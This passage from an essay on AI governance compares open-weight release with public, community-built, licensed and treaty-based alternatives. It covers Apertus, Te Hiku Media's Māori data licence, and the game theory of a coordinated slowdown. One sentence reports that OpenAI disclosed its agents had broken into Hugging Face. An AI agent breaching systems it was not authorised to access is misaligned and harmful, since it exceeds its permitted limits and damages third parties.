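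The Swiss model Apertus, released in September 2025, is among the most complete examples. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. They excluded text from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect it, even if the request came after collection. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in over a thousand languages.

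Switzerland's model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each token. This is below the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk, and a frontier model takes far more. Meta had published a model of the same size, trained on about as much text, more than a year earlier. Switzerland gained a model whose development its citizens can inspect, but it did not catch up with the AI companies.

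Attracting users is another problem. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads, while OLMo 2 7B, a non-profit's fully open model of similar size, had about 29,000. Tan and colleagues see this gap as a reason for more public funding, because the strongest open models come from rich companies that could stop releasing them. A sceptic could reply that people have a choice and prefer the companies' models.

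Tan and colleagues accept that public technology projects are often slow and badly run, and that private interests can take them over. But they argue that well-governed institutions have produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows how to resist private takeover. However, CERN did not have to keep up with competitors that improved their technology every few months, as a public AI institution would. Some of the paper's writers also work for the Public AI Network and Metagov, which promote this kind of institution.

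A government can help without competing at the frontier. Even with the large setup that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, a country could run a strong open model on public servers for its schools and clinics at a small fraction of the cost of building one. The United States already funds a research service of this type, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets academics examine the inner workings of open models without buying the machines. Users would depend on public officials instead of a cloud company, and both users and officials would still depend on Moonshot for the next model.

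Users of a publicly hosted model can also move the same weights to another host if a new government censors the service. Public training is harder to replace, so Ball's warning about state provision is stronger if one government becomes the only buyer. Tan and colleagues mention proposals for several countries to build models together, each through its own public utility, so that no single government could end the work.

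### Models that communities build

People can also pool their own computing resources. BLOOM's volunteers still needed a public supercomputer, but in 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on contributors' computers on three continents. Each site trained its own copy of the model and combined its updates with the other sites' only periodically, which made slow internet connections tolerable.

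INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. This took 6 × 10²² calculations, about a hundredth of what Apertus took. Its contributors showed that they could train a model together, but they were far from the frontier. They supplied the machines, while the company chose the design and the data. Project Tapestry is another attempt to build AI collectively. Any such project has to decide who picks the data and who may leave with the result. A group that decides neither is likely to end up with the informal leaders Freeman described.

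Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has kept much firmer control over a smaller project. In 2018 it asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings and open-source software from Mozilla to train a speech recogniser, and later reported 92% accuracy.

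Technology companies wanted the recordings too, but Te Hiku did not publish or sell them. It feared that a company would use its elders' voices to sell Māori people their own language back. Instead, it wrote a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Under the licence, outsiders have to ask before they use the data, and the benefits should return to the people who supplied it.

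In Ostrom's terms, Te Hiku has a boundary, a way to check each request, and a simple penalty, which is to refuse further access. Its members also share a language and know the institution, as the villagers of Törbel did. Open release would have removed all of this protection. Te Hiku benefited from open tools while withholding the data.

However, a community can control only the data it holds. When OpenAI published its speech recogniser Whisper in 2022, it disclosed that the training data included more than a thousand hours of Māori speech from the internet. Te Hiku objected, but its licence did not cover recordings that other people had put online. The licence still protects the carefully checked recordings on Te Hiku's own servers, which are more useful for training than most of what companies can find on the web.

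This approach works better for data than for powerful general models. A language community has a natural membership and knows its own language best, which gives it a claim to control data in that language. Nobody has a comparable claim to a model trained on much of the internet, and the people it might harm could live anywhere.

### Could countries agree to slow down?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir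 (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*.

The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training.

The headline refers to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 instead of 3.

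An agreement changes the result if the penalty for cheating, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a penalty of just over twice the gain is enough, but if they catch a tenth, it has to be over ten times the gain. Good monitoring therefore makes mild penalties workable, which fits what Ostrom saw in villages. The need for monitoring is also why the signatories wanted the government to start early, since inspection systems take time to build.

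Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But the same chips can train new models or run existing ones, and inspectors couldn't tell which from a count alone. Acheson and Lilienthal foresaw a similar difficulty with uranium plants. Telling the two uses apart would probably require some access to the machines' records, and governments and companies would worry about spying.

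Critics of a slowdown argue that it would favour the leading companies. These companies can afford the paperwork, and a pause could protect their existing business and unreleased models from new competitors. A statement by their employees is bound to attract the suspicion that David Sacks voiced after the Hugging Face break-in. Willison (2026) notes that the statement appeared days after the open letter defending open weights and Anthropic's reply to that letter.

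Whether the charge is right depends on the type of limit. Suppose a leader trains its models with 100 units of compute and a follower with 50. If the rule caps everyone's growth at 50% a year and both grow that fast, after two years the leader has 225 units and the follower 112.5. The ratio is the same, but the gap has more than doubled. If the rule instead caps everyone at 120 units, the leader soon stops, while the follower, still growing 50% a year, reaches 112.5 in two years and almost catches up.

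A ceiling on AI capabilities would hurt the leading developers most, provided it also covered the models they keep for internal use. A limit on how fast capabilities grow would protect them unless smaller developers were exempt. The SAFE AI Act would allow the government to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities", and using that power without such an exemption could protect the leaders. The signatories would mostly lose money from a real slowdown, so self-interest alone doesn't fully explain why they signed.

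International agreement is harder to reach. Any agreement would need to include China, whose leaders have made open release part of their foreign policy. According to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Xi used his July speech to present China as a collaborative partner to other nations, in implicit contrast to America's closed companies. Many of those nations would see a treaty restricting open weights as an attempt to keep AI from them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar complaint by promising its members help with peaceful nuclear power. An AI treaty could promise access to safe models or publicly funded compute.

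A treaty that covers only the training of AI models would leave two gaps, so its members would also need a common rule on publishing weights. If one member lets a developer publish a model above the agreed limit, every country outside the treaty can download it the same day. People can also keep improving models that are already public, at least by fine-tuning them.

Joint research could come sooner than a treaty. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* discusses an international AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN, but warns that it might spread dangerous techniques and give companies an excuse to do less safety work themselves. The laboratory would therefore need strict membership rules, which would again exclude some parties.

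### Open release and its alternatives compared

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who may take part | Can they reverse a decision? | Who can remove the deciders | How others could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The developer | Anyone with enough compute | No | The developer's owners | The developer publishes only when it helps its business |
| Structured access | Usually the developer | Approved users | Yes | The developer's owners | Favoured customers and friendly researchers get in first |
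| Licensing and testing | A regulator | Developers that pass | Yes, until the weights are public | Voters, through the government | Companies write the rules or pay the testers |
| Public AI | Public agencies or universities | Whoever the public body admits | Funding yes, published weights no | Voters, indirectly | Contractors or politicians direct the money |
| Shared building and community licences | Members or their trustees | Members and people they approve | Yes, for anything they have not published | Members, if they have a vote | Whoever supplies the compute sets the terms |
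| International agreement | Governments | Countries that join | Yes, but slowly | Each country's voters, if it has elections | Leading countries set limits that preserve their lead |

Structured access has the three protections that open release lacks (a boundary, monitoring and penalties), but the people affected have no say in the rules. Te Hiku has the same protections and gives its community a say, but only on a small scale. Licensing would have a boundary and strong penalties, but its monitoring would depend on how many good testers the government can hire. International agreement has the weakest monitoring and penalties so far, because no inspectorate for AI exists. A public model whose weights anyone can download offers no more protection against misuse than a private one.

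As the fifth column shows, almost nobody outside a company can remove the people who decide whether to release a model openly or who gets access to a closed one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists several ways to change this without turning the company into a public agency. The company could put major decisions to a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery to resemble the population. It could have a representative panel elect an oversight board. Or a trust run by a committee of randomly chosen or elected people could hold a "golden share", a single share that outvotes all the others.

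Companies have tried the milder versions. Meta has run public deliberations in many countries, and in 2023 OpenAI funded experiments on how the public might set rules for AI systems. In both cases the company chose the questions and was free to ignore the answers. No leading developer has created a golden share for the public, probably because it would be binding.

Several of these arrangements are compatible with open weights. A law can require tests before a model is published without restricting users afterwards. A public body can train an open model or host someone else's. A community can fine-tune an open model on data it keeps private. A developer can give vetted users access first and publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

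Rules that depend on continuing control do not work for openly released models. Once a model's weights are published, a regulator cannot suspend it, an access board cannot expel its users, and countries cannot withdraw it by treaty. For models whose dangers are small or well understood, the benefits of open weights may justify this loss of control. For the most capable models, institutions have to do nearly all their work before release, when they know least about how people will use the model.
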